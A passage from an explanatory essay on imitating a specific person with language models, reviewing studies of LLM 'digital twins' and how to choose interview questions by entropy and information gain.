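| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Adding people's answers to two and a half hours of questions to fourteen demographic facts about them did not reliably improve accuracy. It did raise the correlation, but from a low starting point. Peng and colleagues compare the correlation of 0.197 to the one between people's height and their intelligence.

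A model can improve on one score without improving on the other because the two measure different things. Peng and colleagues imagine two people with similar demographics, one of whom rates their lack of control over life at 2 out of 7 and the other at 4. A model that knows only their demographics might predict 3 for both, while a model with their full histories might predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, so the models are equally accurate, but only the second correctly predicts which person feels less in control.

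The twins also resembled one another too much. Their answers varied less than the participants' answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average a twin's answers were closer to those of the model with no personal information than to those of the person it imitated. The twins were too rational and well informed, and gave nearly perfect answers to factual questions that people got wrong. An imitation of the judge could easily have this fault. If she misremembers a point of law or has a blind spot about psychiatrists, the model may correct her error, which would improve its advice but make it a less accurate imitation.

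Peng and colleagues tried several other models, including Gemini 3 Pro and a GPT-4.1 that they had fine-tuned on the participants' earlier answers, but the best correlation from any version was 0.232. They also trained a conventional statistical model for each outcome, using the same histories and up to 650 other participants' answers to the question being predicted. Even then, the correlation stayed below 0.29, so the questionnaires may not contain much information about how people respond to these situations.

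### Why the two results differ

Part of the explanation is how researchers score the predictions. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, reanalysed the Twin-2K-500 data and the 19 new studies, along with two other datasets. They split each answer into parts. If $z_{pi}$ is person $p$'s answer to question $i$ on a scale from 0 to 100, then

$$z_{pi} = m_i + a_p + b_{pi} + e_{pi}$$

Here $m_i$ is the average answer to the question, $a_p$ is the person's tendency to answer above or below average on everything, $b_{pi}$ is the person's lasting view on this question, and $e_{pi}$ is noise that would change if they answered again.

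Suppose people on average rate telling a dead client's secret to his daughter at 55 out of 100, and the judge rates it at 20. Of the 35-point difference, perhaps 5 points come from her habit of giving low ratings, 5 from her mood that day, and 25 from her settled view about dead clients, which is the reason to imitate her rather than someone else.

Ahn and colleagues used repeated questions in Twin-2K-500 to estimate how large these parts usually are. Lasting views on particular questions accounted for 55% of the variation around the average answers, general tendencies for 6% and noise for 39%. The twins recovered about a tenth of the lasting, question-specific part, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of it. This information can therefore be collected, but only by asking people the same questions that a twin is supposed to answer without their being asked.

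A model can score above 70% on accuracy without capturing anything specific to the individual. In Ahn and colleagues' reconstruction of the original Twin-2K-500 test, the twins scored 72.7%, and the participants scored 81.6% when they repeated the questions. Predicting the average of other people's answers for every participant scored 75.6%. The twins had seemed to cover more than half of the distance from random guessing to human consistency, but they cover none of the distance when it is measured from the average answer. This comparison is a little unfair to the twins, because calculating the average requires asking other people the question first.

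Personal history still helped the twins predict how each person differed from the average, but only a little. In the 19 new studies, the squared correlation between the predicted and actual deviations from the average was 0.1% with no personal information, 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with the full history. It fell almost to zero when Ahn and colleagues shuffled the predictions so that each participant got someone else's, so the predictions did reflect something specific to each person.

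*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that used people's writing to predict their answers to a personality questionnaire. In many set-ups, the predictions stayed close to typical scores for the population or to the models' own default guesses, and low average error hid this. The clearest exceptions were a few combinations of model and trait, mostly with GPT-4.

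Scoring cannot account for Park and colleagues' result, because predictions from their interviews beat guessing the most common answer by ten points. The choice of test questions probably matters more. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, point out that the American Voices interview covers many of the same areas as the survey that followed it, including politics, values and family background. Park and colleagues had removed 27 survey questions that duplicated or nearly duplicated an interview question. Even so, they found that a typical interview contained the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions and gave some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. Peng and colleagues' participants, by contrast, were reacting to things that their earlier questionnaires had barely covered.

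How well the twins predict individuals also depends on the topic within Twin-2K-500. On ten questions about which policies a person supports, the question-specific views that the twins recovered accounted for 13.4% of the variation around the average. On 29 other questions they accounted for only 0.4%, although people's views were about as stable on both sets. Ahn and colleagues could not tell whether the histories lacked the relevant information or the model failed to use it.

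A good interview for imitating the judge covers what the model will need, so overlap between interview and test is fine. But because of this overlap, Park and colleagues' figures measure how well a model can fill in answers close to what a person has already discussed. The researchers acknowledge this, noting that an interview about fashion would not be worth conducting to predict how people exercise. Similarly, an interview about the judge's childhood and politics might be of little help in predicting the judge's views on medical secrets.

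Fine-tuning also generalised poorly. In both datasets where Ahn and colleagues could compare a fine-tuned model with the original, the fine-tuned one recovered less of people's question-specific views. In another dataset, a model trained on 170 social science studies explained 7.6% of the variation around the average in those studies but only 0.7% in 40 studies it had not seen. The large gain in Park and colleagues' experiment came from training on other people's answers to the test questions. No one in these experiments trained a separate model on one person's extensive answers, which is the last step Leong proposes.

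### Using a twin in place of the person

Researchers would like digital twins to answer some questions in place of people, as would a project that has used up its twenty hours with the judge. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) calculated how much human questioning the twins could replace. Their method combines real answers from some participants with predictions for others. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's answers within each experimental condition, even unlimited predictions can reduce the variance of the estimate by at most a fraction $\rho^2$.

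Across 12 behavioural experiments from Twin-2K-500, the median correlation was 0.028, which would save less than 0.1%. The highest was 0.26, which would save 6.7%. Wang and colleagues then tested whether twins could make up the shortfall if a study recruited only 90% of its intended participants. At the experiments' actual sizes, this failed in all 500 attempts for each experiment.

Many of these twins resembled people as a group. In an experiment on framing, where the wording of a choice influences what people choose, the effect was 0.94 standard deviations for the twins and 0.76 for the people. But the correlation between individual twins and their humans was 0.003, so the twins reproduced a well-known finding about people in general but did not predict who was more susceptible to it.

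Wang and colleagues also tested the twins on how much Democrats and Republicans exaggerate each other's hostility. This should have suited the twins better, because a person's party is relevant to the answer. The best of six models, GPT-5.4, reached an average correlation of 0.22, which is higher than most of the earlier results but still too low for the twins to replace more than a few human answers.

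### Predicting a change of opinion

The judge's advisers would often bring her a new fact and ask whether it changes her mind. Li, Mo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *HugAgent*, which covered people's views on healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning (the rules on what may be built where). A chatbot interviewed each participant, asking follow-up questions about the reasons for their views. Participants also answered a separate questionnaire about how they would respond to new circumstances, such as how their opinion of surveillance cameras would change if the footage were kept for only two days and checked only after a problem. After quality checks, 54 of more than 120 participants remained.

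Models then had two tasks. In the first, they used part of the interview to predict the person's present beliefs, such as whether more reliable technology would make the person more favourable to cameras. In the second, they predicted the person's opinions and reasons under the new circumstances. A predicted rating in the second task counted as correct if it was within one point of the person's own on a five-point scale, or within two points on a ten-point scale.

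| | Present beliefs | New circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 65.8% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4o, demographics only | 58.5% | 39.8% |
| GPT-4o, person's interview on a different topic | 58.6% | 44.6% |
| GPT-4o, person's interview on the same topic | 74.7% | 63.1% |
| Best model on each task | 77.6% | 68.6% |
| Participants two weeks later | 84.8% | 85.7% |

GPT-4o predicted individuals much better from interviews on the same topic than from demographics. But demographics were a weak baseline, since giving everyone the most common answer was far more accurate. Measured from the most common answer, the best models closed about 62% of the gap to human consistency on present beliefs and 38% on new circumstances. These percentages are uncertain because the figures for human consistency come from only 13 people.

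GPT-4o's predictions depended on having the right person's interview. When Li and colleagues gave it another participant's interview on the same topic, its score for new circumstances fell to 39.3%, about the same as with demographics alone. Given a person's views on a different topic, such as zoning, GPT-4o predicted their present beliefs about cameras no better than it did from their age and education. On this evidence, the judge's rulings on medical secrets might help a model with other medical secrets but do little for a question about a dead client's letters, though a project would be hoping for that kind of extension.

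Longer interviews did not improve predictions for new circumstances either. As Li and colleagues included more exchanges in the prompt, predictions of present beliefs improved by up to five points, though this could have been chance. Predictions for new circumstances changed by no more than one point. With one model, Qwen-plus, the full interview worked better than every shorter version for only two of the 54 participants on each topic. Removing the most informative exchanges hurt predictions more than replacing later, less informative ones with unrelated text.

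The models typically erred by predicting that people would not change their minds. On healthcare, GPT-4o was right about whether an opinion would change only 49% of the time, but when it correctly predicted a change, it usually got the direction right. Byrnes objected to imitation on the grounds that a copy cannot follow a person through years of learning, but these models often missed changes of opinion within a single questionnaire.

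### Interviews and moral dilemmas

The study closest to the judge's situation is *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026). An AI system interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each, asking for stories from ten areas of psychology and following up on whatever was unclear, inconsistent or emotionally charged. Participants then answered 25 questions about everyday dilemmas in which values or obligations conflict, and GPT-5 tried to predict their answers.

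GPT-5 scored 0.400 with the full interview, 0.388 with a summary of it, and 0.392 with no information about the person. Predicting that each participant would give the other participants' most common answer scored 0.407. The sample was small, but the results rule out an improvement of more than about three percentage points.

To find out why, Su and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, examine 453 wrong predictions on the multiple-choice questions. In 85% of cases it found nothing in the transcript that would have distinguished the person's choice from the other options. GPT-5 had overlooked relevant passages in 4% of cases, failed to combine evidence from different parts of the interview in another 4%, and reasoned badly from the right passage in 7%. In those last cases, it tended to assume that people would follow rules, keep the peace and honour every obligation, when they had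 been more pragmatic.

Knowing a person's answer may bias an examiner's judgement of whether the transcript contains evidence for it, so Su and colleagues had the examiner go through the transcripts again without seeing anyone's answers. It found something relevant to about half of the dilemmas, but an explicit statement about the kind of situation in question in only nine of 782 cases. Where it found evidence, the option the evidence favoured was the person's actual choice 35% of the time, whereas always guessing the most common answer would have been right in 48% of the same cases. A second examiner, an OpenAI model, came to similar conclusions, but no human checked either examiner's work.

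The interviews did contain information about the participants. When the follow-up questions were included, GPT-5 guessed people's Myers–Briggs personality type correctly 54% of the time, up from 33%. Su and colleagues conclude that such interviews bring out people's traits but not the policies they use to make decisions. The judge might talk about loyalty and honesty, and a model would learn that she values both, but not which she would put first when a dead man's daughter asks what he confessed.

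Participants answered the dilemmas only once, so the study did not measure how stable their choices were. If people would often choose differently a week later, even a perfect interview would only partly help a model predict them. A retired judge who has written about confidentiality for years may well have firmer views on it than a volunteer has on a dilemma he has just read, which would make her easier to predict.

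Deng and colleagues found that interviews helped slightly. They interviewed American homeowners about windows and doors for half an hour, then showed them real advertisements and marketing claims. When the interview used a fixed list of questions, adding it to demographics raised the twins' accuracy on ratings from 0.726 to 0.742, and their agreement with how people ranked the claims from 0.260 to 0.344, where 1 is perfect agreement. An AI interviewer that asked follow-up questions got people to say 50% more, but the resulting twins were no more accurate. Su and colleagues also found no advantage for follow-ups adapted to the person over fixed ones.

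Deng and colleagues did improve a twin's predictions with one addition. When they told it how its human had responded to one advertisement, it better predicted that person's ratings of another. Together with the results on policy questions and on interviews about the same topic, this suggests that trainers should ask the judge about cases that closely resemble the ones her imitation will face. Leong's plan to collect responses to the kinds of question that matter to the project fits this evidence better than a long interview about the judge's life and values would.

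It is still unclear how closely the questions must resemble the decisions being predicted. Su and colleagues also asked 26 participants four fixed questions designed to reveal how they make decisions, including one about a forced compromise and one about a rule they had broken. GPT-5 often cited the answers, but its predictions did not improve. A project may have to describe a specific conflict, such as a doctor who knows that a patient's sister is at risk, and ask the person being imitated what should happen next.

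### A model of Daniel Dennett

An early experiment imitated someone much more like Leong's intended subjects. *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023) describes how Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser trained GPT-3 on the writings of Daniel Dennett, a leading philosopher of mind who was then alive. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions. For each question, they showed readers Dennett's answer among several from the model and asked them to pick out his.

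Random guessing would have been right 20% of the time. Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time, and people with no background in philosophy scored near chance. *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of language models in research, notes that the experts did worse than expected.

GPT-3 dates from 2020 and was far weaker than current models, so a similar experiment today would probably fool more people. The model was trained only on Dennett's existing writing, and his live answers were used only to test it, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on interviews with him would have improved the imitation.

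The Dennett test also doesn't measure accuracy in the sense that the other studies do. Readers judged which answer sounded most like Dennett, and an answer can use his vocabulary and his manner of arguing while defending a position he would reject. A stricter test would have asked him which of the model's answers he agreed with, or had experts compare the positions without knowing who had taken them. This difference matters a great deal for an adviser, because most people who consulted an imitation of the judge would know her work no better than the ordinary readers knew Dennett's, and would have little chance of noticing an answer that sounded like her but was wrong.

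Dennett died in 2024. Researchers could train a newer model on his books, but they could only compare its answers to new questions with what he had already said.

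## Finding the questions a model is least sure about

Even a good interviewer would spend some of the judge's twenty hours on questions whose answers the trainers could have guessed. Leong would look for cases where the model is especially unsure what she would say, and ask her about those. This is active querying: the model's present state decides which question comes next. In outline, the trainers would:

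1. Build several models of the judge from what she has said so far.
2. Collect candidate questions, which people or a language model can write.
3. Have every model predict her answer to every candidate.
4. Score each candidate by how much her answer should teach them about her.
5. Ask her the question with the highest score.
6. Update the models with her answer and go back to step 2.

Most of the difficulty is in step 4, because a model can be unsure for two reasons, and the judge's answer helps with only one of them.

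### Uncertainty about the judge and her own wavering

Suppose a bus driver tells his doctor that he has started drinking again but has not yet driven drunk. The model assigns a 50% probability to the judge saying that the doctor should tell the bus company.

Perhaps the trainers don't know her view. She may have a firm one that she has never written down, and then a single answer would settle the matter. Or perhaps they know her very well and she is torn. She might tell the company on Monday and keep quiet on Thursday, so her answer on either day would be weak evidence of what she would do next time. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty epistemic and the second aleatoric.

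Ahn and colleagues estimated the noise in Twin-2K-500 and found that people waver often enough to matter. A project that always asked about the most evenly balanced cases could use many of its questions to collect noise.

A single prediction of 50% does not show whether the judge wavers or the model lacks information about her view. The trainers therefore need several models of her, each plausible given her answers so far. If every model puts the chance of "yes" near 50%, they all predict that she wavers. If some put it at 90% and others at 10%, they all predict that she has a firm view but differ on what it is. Her answer would then be evidence for some models and against others.

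### Entropy and information gain

Entropy measures, in bits, how spread out a model's probabilities over the possible answers are:

$$H(y) = -\sum_{y} p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain, 1 bit for even odds between two answers, and about 0.47 bits for odds of 90 to 10. It is also the average log loss the model would have if its probabilities were correct.

Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, used Claude Shannon's work on information to measure what an experiment should teach. He had in mind experiments whose purpose is to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision. For an interview, each question is an experiment. If $\theta$ stands for which model of the judge is right, the information gain from question $x$ is the expected fall in uncertainty about $\theta$ after hearing her answer $y$:

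$$\text{Gain}(x) = H(\theta) - \sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\, H(\theta \mid x, y)$$

The same quantity can be written in terms of her answers:

$$\text{Gain}(x) = H(y \mid x) - \sum_{\theta} p(\theta)\, H(y \mid x, \theta)$$

The first term is the entropy of the models' combined prediction. The second is the average entropy of their separate predictions, which represents her wavering. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the uncertainty that comes from the models disagreeing.

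Suppose the trainers have three models of the judge and consider each equally likely to be right. Question A is about the bus driver, and all three models predict that the judge could give either answer. Question B is whether a lawyer should tell a dead client's secret to his daughter. Two models have learned from the judge's essays that confidentiality is meant to protect the client, so they predict that she would let the lawyer tell the daughter. The third has learned that it is meant to protect public trust in lawyers, so it predicts that she would want the secret kept even after the client's death.

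| | Chance of "yes" in each model | Combined chance | Entropy | Average entropy of separate models | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Question B | 90%, 90%, 10% | 63% | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

Trainers will ask A if they pick the question with the highest entropy, and B if they pick the one with the highest information gain. Leong's phrase "especially unsure" fits either rule, but the choice matters a great deal because trainers who ask A learn nothing about which model is right.

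Suppose they ask B and the judge says no. Bayes' rule multiplies each model's weight by the probability it gave that answer, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The probabilities of "no" were 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, so the new weights are 1/11, 1/11 and 9/11. Uncertainty about which model is right falls from 1.58 bits to 0.87. If she had said yes, the weights would have become 9/19, 9/19 and 1/19, and the uncertainty would have fallen only to 1.24 bits, because two models would still be equally likely. The average of the two reductions, weighted by the probability of each answer, is 0.48 bits, the figure in the table.

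The accuracy of the update depends on how well the models estimate how much she wavers. If the models had given 99% and 1% instead of 90% and 10%, a single "no" would have put 98% of the weight on the third model. If she had merely been in a strict mood that day, the trainers would need several more answers to undo the mistake. They can guard against this by asking some questions twice and checking whether she changes her answer as often as the models predicted.

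### Measuring disagreement

Using disagreement to choose questions is older than language models. In *Query by Committee* (1992), Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed training a committee of models on the same examples, then asking about a case on which the committee splits in half. They illustrated this with a game in which the learner tries to find a secret number between 0 and 1 by naming numbers and hearing whether the secret is higher or lower. Always naming the midpoint of the remaining range gives exactly 1 bit per question, so ten questions narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original width. Ten random guesses leave about a sixth on average, because more and more of them fall in places the learner has already ruled out.

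Unlike the secret number, people's answers can change. Suppose each committee member votes by drawing an answer at random from its own probabilities. On question A, all three models give each of the two answers a 50% chance, so their votes would split three times out of four even though the models agree completely about the judge. Trainers should therefore compare the models' probabilities instead of single votes. Seung and colleagues also noticed that disagreements become harder to find as the committee improves, so trainers would have to screen more and more candidate questions to find each one worth asking.

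Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, made the second formula for information gain practical and named the method BALD, for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. It picks the question on which the models' combined prediction is most uncertain while each model's own prediction is confident. The second formula needs only the predictions the models already make, whereas the first requires updating beliefs for every possible answer to every candidate question, or 1,500 updates for 500 questions with three options each. Houlsby and colleagues also warn that choosing by entropy alone can perform very poorly when answers are noisy, because the learner keeps choosing the noisiest cases.

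BALD selects one question at a time, without planning later ones. A question that seems uninformative now might lead to a very informative one later, but finding the best whole sequence takes too much computation for all but small problems. Earlier theoretical work cited by Houlsby and colleagues found that choosing one question at a time can work nearly as well as the best sequence.

### Learning what the project needs to know

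A question can reveal a lot about the judge and still be useless. For example, the trainers don't know whether she takes sugar in her tea, and she would give the same answer every time. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) notes that a system that recommends films may be very unsure which ice cream someone prefers, but finding out won't help it recommend a film.

The difference can be large even when every question is about confidentiality. Suppose the project's main goal is to learn whether the judge would let a historian read a dead client's letters. Model 1 gives "yes" a 90% chance, while models 2 and 3 give it 10%. Question B, about the client's daughter, separates model 3 from the other two. Question C, about whether an archive may open a lawyer's files after a hundred years, separates model 1 from the other two, as the question about the letters does.

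B and C have the same information gain about which model is right, 0.48 bits. But asking C would reduce uncertainty about the letters by 0.28 bits on average, compared with only 0.07 for B. B helps less because a "yes" leaves models 1 and 2 equally likely, and they disagree about the letters.

A project should first choose a set of target questions that represent what its users will ask, and then score each candidate question by how much its answer would reveal about the answers to the targets. This fits the evidence that interviews help most when they cover the same topics as the test. The choice of targets matters because, if they are all about lawyers and doctors, the method will not select questions about priests or journalists to ask the judge.

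### A new person as a mixture of personas

The example began with three models of the judge, but trainers may have none at the start of a real interview. In *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors*, Wang, Wu and Zeevi (2026) instead start with a large set of AI personas and assume that a new person probably resembles a few of them.

They took 2,058 personas from Twin-2K-500, each based on a real participant's answers. The new person faces a survey of 91 questions about values, each with four options in order. Five are targets, which the system has to predict without asking, and it may choose from the other 86. The method runs as follows:

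1. Before any interview, give a language model each persona's profile and each question, and have it state a probability for every option. Call the probability that persona $\theta$ gives answer $k$ to question $x$ $\mu_{\theta,x,k}$.
2. Give each persona a starting weight $w_\theta$. The weights can be equal, or they can come from earlier respondents, so that personas who resemble few real people count for less.
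3. Predict the new person's answer to any question by averaging over the personas:

$$p(y_x = k) = \sum_{\theta} w_\theta\, \mu_{\theta,x,k}$$

4. For each question the system may still ask, imagine each possible answer in turn. Work out what the weights would become and how much entropy would remain in the predictions for the targets. Then average over the answers according to how likely they are:

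$$S(x) = \sum_{k} p(y_x = k) \sum_{t \in \text{targets}} H(y_t \mid y_x = k)$$

5. Ask the question with the lowest $S(x)$.
6. When the person gives answer $k$, multiply each weight by $\mu_{\theta,x,k}$ and rescale the weights to add up to 1. Go back to step 3 until the questions run out.

Step 1 accounts for nearly all the expense because it takes about 187,000 predictions from the language model. Wang, Wu and Zeevi used GPT-5-mini and told it to allow for realistic human uncertainty instead of assuming that a persona always answers the same way. The remaining steps are simple arithmetic. A laptop ran through all 86 questions for 17,692 people in about 40 minutes, so nobody would have to wait for the next question.

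The method predicted real survey respondents' answers better than standard adaptive tests, although a list of questions fixed in advance sometimes did better in longer interviews. Wang, Wu and Zeevi suggest that when the first few answers happen to favour the wrong personas, the adaptive version can then choose questions that distinguish between those personas and fail to correct the error.

This danger seems greater for the judge than for a typical respondent. The update only compares personas. If her answers had a probability of one in a million under one persona and one in ten million under another, the first would end up with ten times the weight of the second, though neither is much like her. The stock of personas consists of ordinary Americans who took a long survey, and it may include nobody who has spent decades thinking about confidentiality. A project could replace it with a few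 hundred rival descriptions of the judge herself, all consistent with her essays, but somebody would have to make sure that at least one was roughly right.

The method also assumes that the answers are independent of each other once the persona is known, but real answers are not. If the trainers give the judge two nearly identical cases on a day when she feels lenient, the update will count her mood as two separate pieces of evidence.

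Other recent systems use complete sets of answers to learn which preferences or opinions go together. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) fits a small statistical model to complete profiles of what simulated users want from an AI assistant. Users who like detailed explanations, for example, often like worked examples too, so an answer about one also changes the prediction for the other. The system can then choose questions by entropy or by information gain, and Bose and colleagues note that entropy ignores these connections. For wise subjects, this approach would need a fair number of people who had all answered the same long list of questions.

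*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) summarises each person as 32 numbers, with an estimate of how uncertain each one is. To choose a question, it draws 64 possible versions of the person from that estimate and uses them as a committee. It scores each question by how much the answer should reveal about the target answers. Unlike the other methods here, it also has a rule for stopping. The interview ends when the best remaining question scores less than a set fraction of the first question's score. That rule could free hours of the judge's time for other uses, such as asking her to explain her answers.

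### Estimating uncertainty when the answer is free text

All these calculations need a probability for every possible answer. Assigning these probabilities is easy with four options, but the judge's most useful answers may be several paragraphs long, and she could express the same view in thousands of ways.

The easiest way is to ask the model how confident it is. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 estimate, from 0 to 1, the probability that a person would say yes. In pilot tests that asked for a plain yes or no, GPT-4 sometimes gave the same answer to every question. Wang, Wu and Zeevi also used stated probabilities, but acknowledge that these can change with the wording of the prompt and that there is little theoretical reason to trust them. A model may output 70% just because people often write that number when they are fairly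 sure.

Trainers who can see a model's next-token probabilities can use those instead. This works well if the answer is a single letter, such as A or B. With a longer answer, the probability of any exact wording is tiny and depends as much on style as on the verdict. Companies also withhold these probabilities for many of their best models, though a project that fine-tuned an open model would have them.

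A third approach is to have the model answer the same question many times and group the replies by meaning. Suppose it answers the question about the daughter ten times as the judge. The answer is to keep the secret in six replies, to go to a court in three and to tell the daughter in one. The entropy over these groups, which researchers call semantic entropy, is 1.30 bits. If the trainers instead counted every differently worded reply as a separate answer, they would get 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten replies, whatever the replies meant.

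Semantic entropy depends on how the answers are grouped, and another language model usually does the grouping. That model could group "Keep silent unless a court orders otherwise" with silence or with asking a court, and the choice changes the score. Semantic entropy from a single model also mixes the model's uncertainty about the judge with the judge's own wavering, so by itself it would lead the trainers back to question A.

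To separate the two, they could train several adapters on her answers, each with a different random starting point or a different part of the data left out. They would then draw ten replies from each adapter, group all the replies together and apply the second formula for information gain. If two adapters told the daughter in nine replies out of ten and a third did so in one, the information gain would be 0.48 bits, as in question B.

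Small samples make this unreliable. Three adapters that agreed perfectly would still produce slightly different mixtures of replies by chance. With ten replies from each adapter and two equally likely groups of replies, chance alone adds roughly 0.05 bits of apparent gain on average. With five groups, it adds about 0.2 bits. Since the trainers pick the highest score out of hundreds of candidates, they would often pick a question that scored high only by chance. Drawing more replies for the leading candidates would fix much of this, but it would take more computing.

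*Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2026) avoids grouping. It aims to find the best of several language models using few human-written reference answers, so it looks for questions on which the plausible candidates give dissimilar replies. A reference answer is unlikely to separate two models that reply alike. The judge's trainers could treat each adapter as a candidate and her answer as the reference. But similarity is a rough guide to agreement, since two replies may share nearly every word except "not", or reach the same verdict in very different styles.

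A more serious problem with every method that compares adapters is that the adapters share a base model and most of their training data, so they can all be wrong in the same way. If three adapters inherit the assumption that people follow rules, which Su and colleagues noticed in GPT-5, they may all assign 95% probability to the judge following a rule she would in fact break. The information gain will be close to zero, so the trainers will never ask her about that rule.

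The simplest protection is to ask some questions at random. The 40 held-out questions can serve this purpose if the trainers choose them without looking at the scores. They need to choose them this way anyway, because a test of the hardest cases would not show how often the imitation is right in normal use.

### Letting the model write the questions

A scoring method can only pick the best question on the list, so somebody has to write a good list. Language models can now do much of this work, and researchers have given them varying amounts of freedom.

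Li, Tamkin and colleagues simply told GPT-4 to ask informative questions, taking earlier answers into account. They call this generative active task elicitation, or GATE, and tried three forms: concrete cases to judge, yes-or-no questions and open-ended questions. Their 388 participants each spent five minutes on one method and one topic. The topics were which articles they wanted to read, which email addresses a website should accept, and when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. GPT-4 then predicted the participants' answers to new cases.

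Predictions were generally better after questioning than with no information about the person. On all three topics, yes-or-no questions also led to better predictions than a paragraph in which participants described their own preferences, though the study was too small to confirm the difference for the loaf of bread. One participant had written that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. People may state a rule without having thought of the exceptions, so there is good reason to ask the judge about specific cases as well as her principles.

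GATE doesn't calculate uncertainty. It relied on GPT-4 to judge which questions would be informative, and models are not always good at this. Bose and colleagues cite an evaluation in which 29% of models' attempts to find out what users wanted led to responses that fit those users worse than generic ones. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) studies how models differ in the kinds of information they tend to seek. Two projects that interviewed the judge with different models might therefore learn about different sides of her. The paper's simulation had no written questions or natural-language replies, so it isn't clear how large the effect would be in a real interview.

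BED-LLM uses information gain to choose among questions written by a language model. At each turn, the model lists many hypotheses about the thing to be learned and discards any that conflict with earlier answers. It then writes a varied set of multiple-choice questions and estimates how likely each answer would be under every remaining hypothesis. The program asks the question with the highest information gain.

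Choudhury and colleagues tested this on the game of 20 Questions, with a second language model giving the answers. They also removed or replaced parts of the method to see which ones mattered. These are the results when GPT-4o had to identify 100 celebrities:

| How the program chose each question | Celebrities identified |
|---|---|
| The model wrote one question | 45% |
| The model reasoned first, then wrote one question | 63% |
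| The model picked from the same kind of list that BED-LLM uses | 50% |
| Highest entropy | 64% |
| Highest information gain, without discarding conflicting hypotheses | 52% |
| Highest information gain (full BED-LLM) | 86% |

The model was poor at picking the most informative question, so writing a list of good ones was not enough. Calculating how much information each question would provide did not help much when the hypotheses were bad. Choudhury and colleagues found that models tend to be overconfident about a few hypotheses and often propose ones that earlier answers have already ruled out.

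The judge is harder to pin down than a celebrity, because whether someone was born in Europe has a definite answer and wrong guesses are easy to eliminate. A second test is closer to interviewing the judge. The program asked simulated users five questions about their taste in films and then recommended some. BED-LLM's advantage was smaller in this test, and choosing questions by entropy did no better than letting the model write one question. No human answered questions in either test. Li, Tamkin and colleagues had found that GPT-4 could stand in for people fairly well on articles and email addresses, but not on moral questions, so success with simulated users is weak evidence about interviews with a moral thinker.

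Where a bad question could do harm, people can write the questions and let the model choose among them. Gui, Zandi and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Question Selection from a Large Question Bank for Field Recovery*, did this for psychiatric intake interviews, using 655 questions written by clinicians. At each turn the program drew up to 40 unused questions at random, and GPT-4o picked the one it judged most likely to reveal something new about a synthetic patient. The clinicians who advised them wanted a vetted list because a model writing freely might ask something unsafe or misleading. A misleading question to the judge would be less dangerous, but it could still waste her time or push her towards an answer. Experts in legal and medical ethics could write several hundred cases for her, and a program could choose among them by information gain instead of relying on GPT-4o's judgement,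 as Gui and colleagues did.

BED-LLM uses only multiple-choice questions because its inventors do not trust entropy estimates for long answers. Xu and colleagues also choose questions only when the answers have fixed options, and say that nobody yet knows which questions are most informative about what a person would write. The trainers can work around this by using fixed options to choose the question and then letting the judge answer however she likes. Participants in the GATE study could answer even yes-or-no questions freely, which let one of them make a distinction that a plain yes or no would have lost. Asked about stealing bread from a large corporation to feed a family, this participant replied that it would be fine for the family's sake but a problem if the aim was to get back at the corporation.

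## Whether chosen questions beat random ones

Trainers need several models of the judge and a good deal of computing to choose questions by information gain, but not to pick them at random from the same list. If they hold out 40 of the judge's 200 answers for testing, the extra work is worthwhile only if 160 chosen questions produce a better imitation than 160 random ones. Nobody has tested this with a model fine-tuned on one person. The nearest evidence comes from surveys, simulations and short experiments, and the results depend heavily on how well the starting model fits the person.

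### Adaptive and fixed questions in a large survey

Wang, Wu and Zeevi made the largest comparison, with 17,692 real respondents to a survey about values. They used about 71,000 other respondents to set the starting weights of their personas. They measured how well each method predicted five target answers using log loss in nats, where giving each of the four options an equal chance would score 1.386.

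The random method drew a new question for each person at each step. The adaptive method chose each question based on the person's answers so far. For the fixed set, a program used the same personas to choose informative questions before anyone had answered, and everyone got the same list.

| Questions asked | Random | Adaptive | Fixed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.033 | 1.019 | 1.039 |
| 10 | 1.022 | 1.006 | 1.020 |
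| 15 | 1.015 | 1.001 | 0.991 |
| 20 | 1.010 | 0.999 | 0.977 |
| 50 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.988 |
| All 86 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

Five adaptive questions worked about as well as 12 random ones, and ten worked about as well as 28. By 15 questions, however, the fixed set was doing better than both other methods. Its predictions were best after 20 questions and got worse as the other 66 answers were added.

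The differences are small in absolute terms. After 20 questions, the model assigned a person's actual answer an average probability of 36.4% with random questions, 36.8% with adaptive ones and 37.6% with the fixed set. These averages are geometric means, which correspond to the average log loss.

The fixed set's lead is also less certain than the large sample makes it look, because it comes from one list of questions and one set of five targets. When Wang, Wu and Zeevi gave everyone the same randomly drawn list, it scored 1.036 after 20 questions, compared with 1.010 when each person got different random questions. One list can therefore do much better or worse than another by luck, however many people are tested.

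### How a wrong starting model does damage

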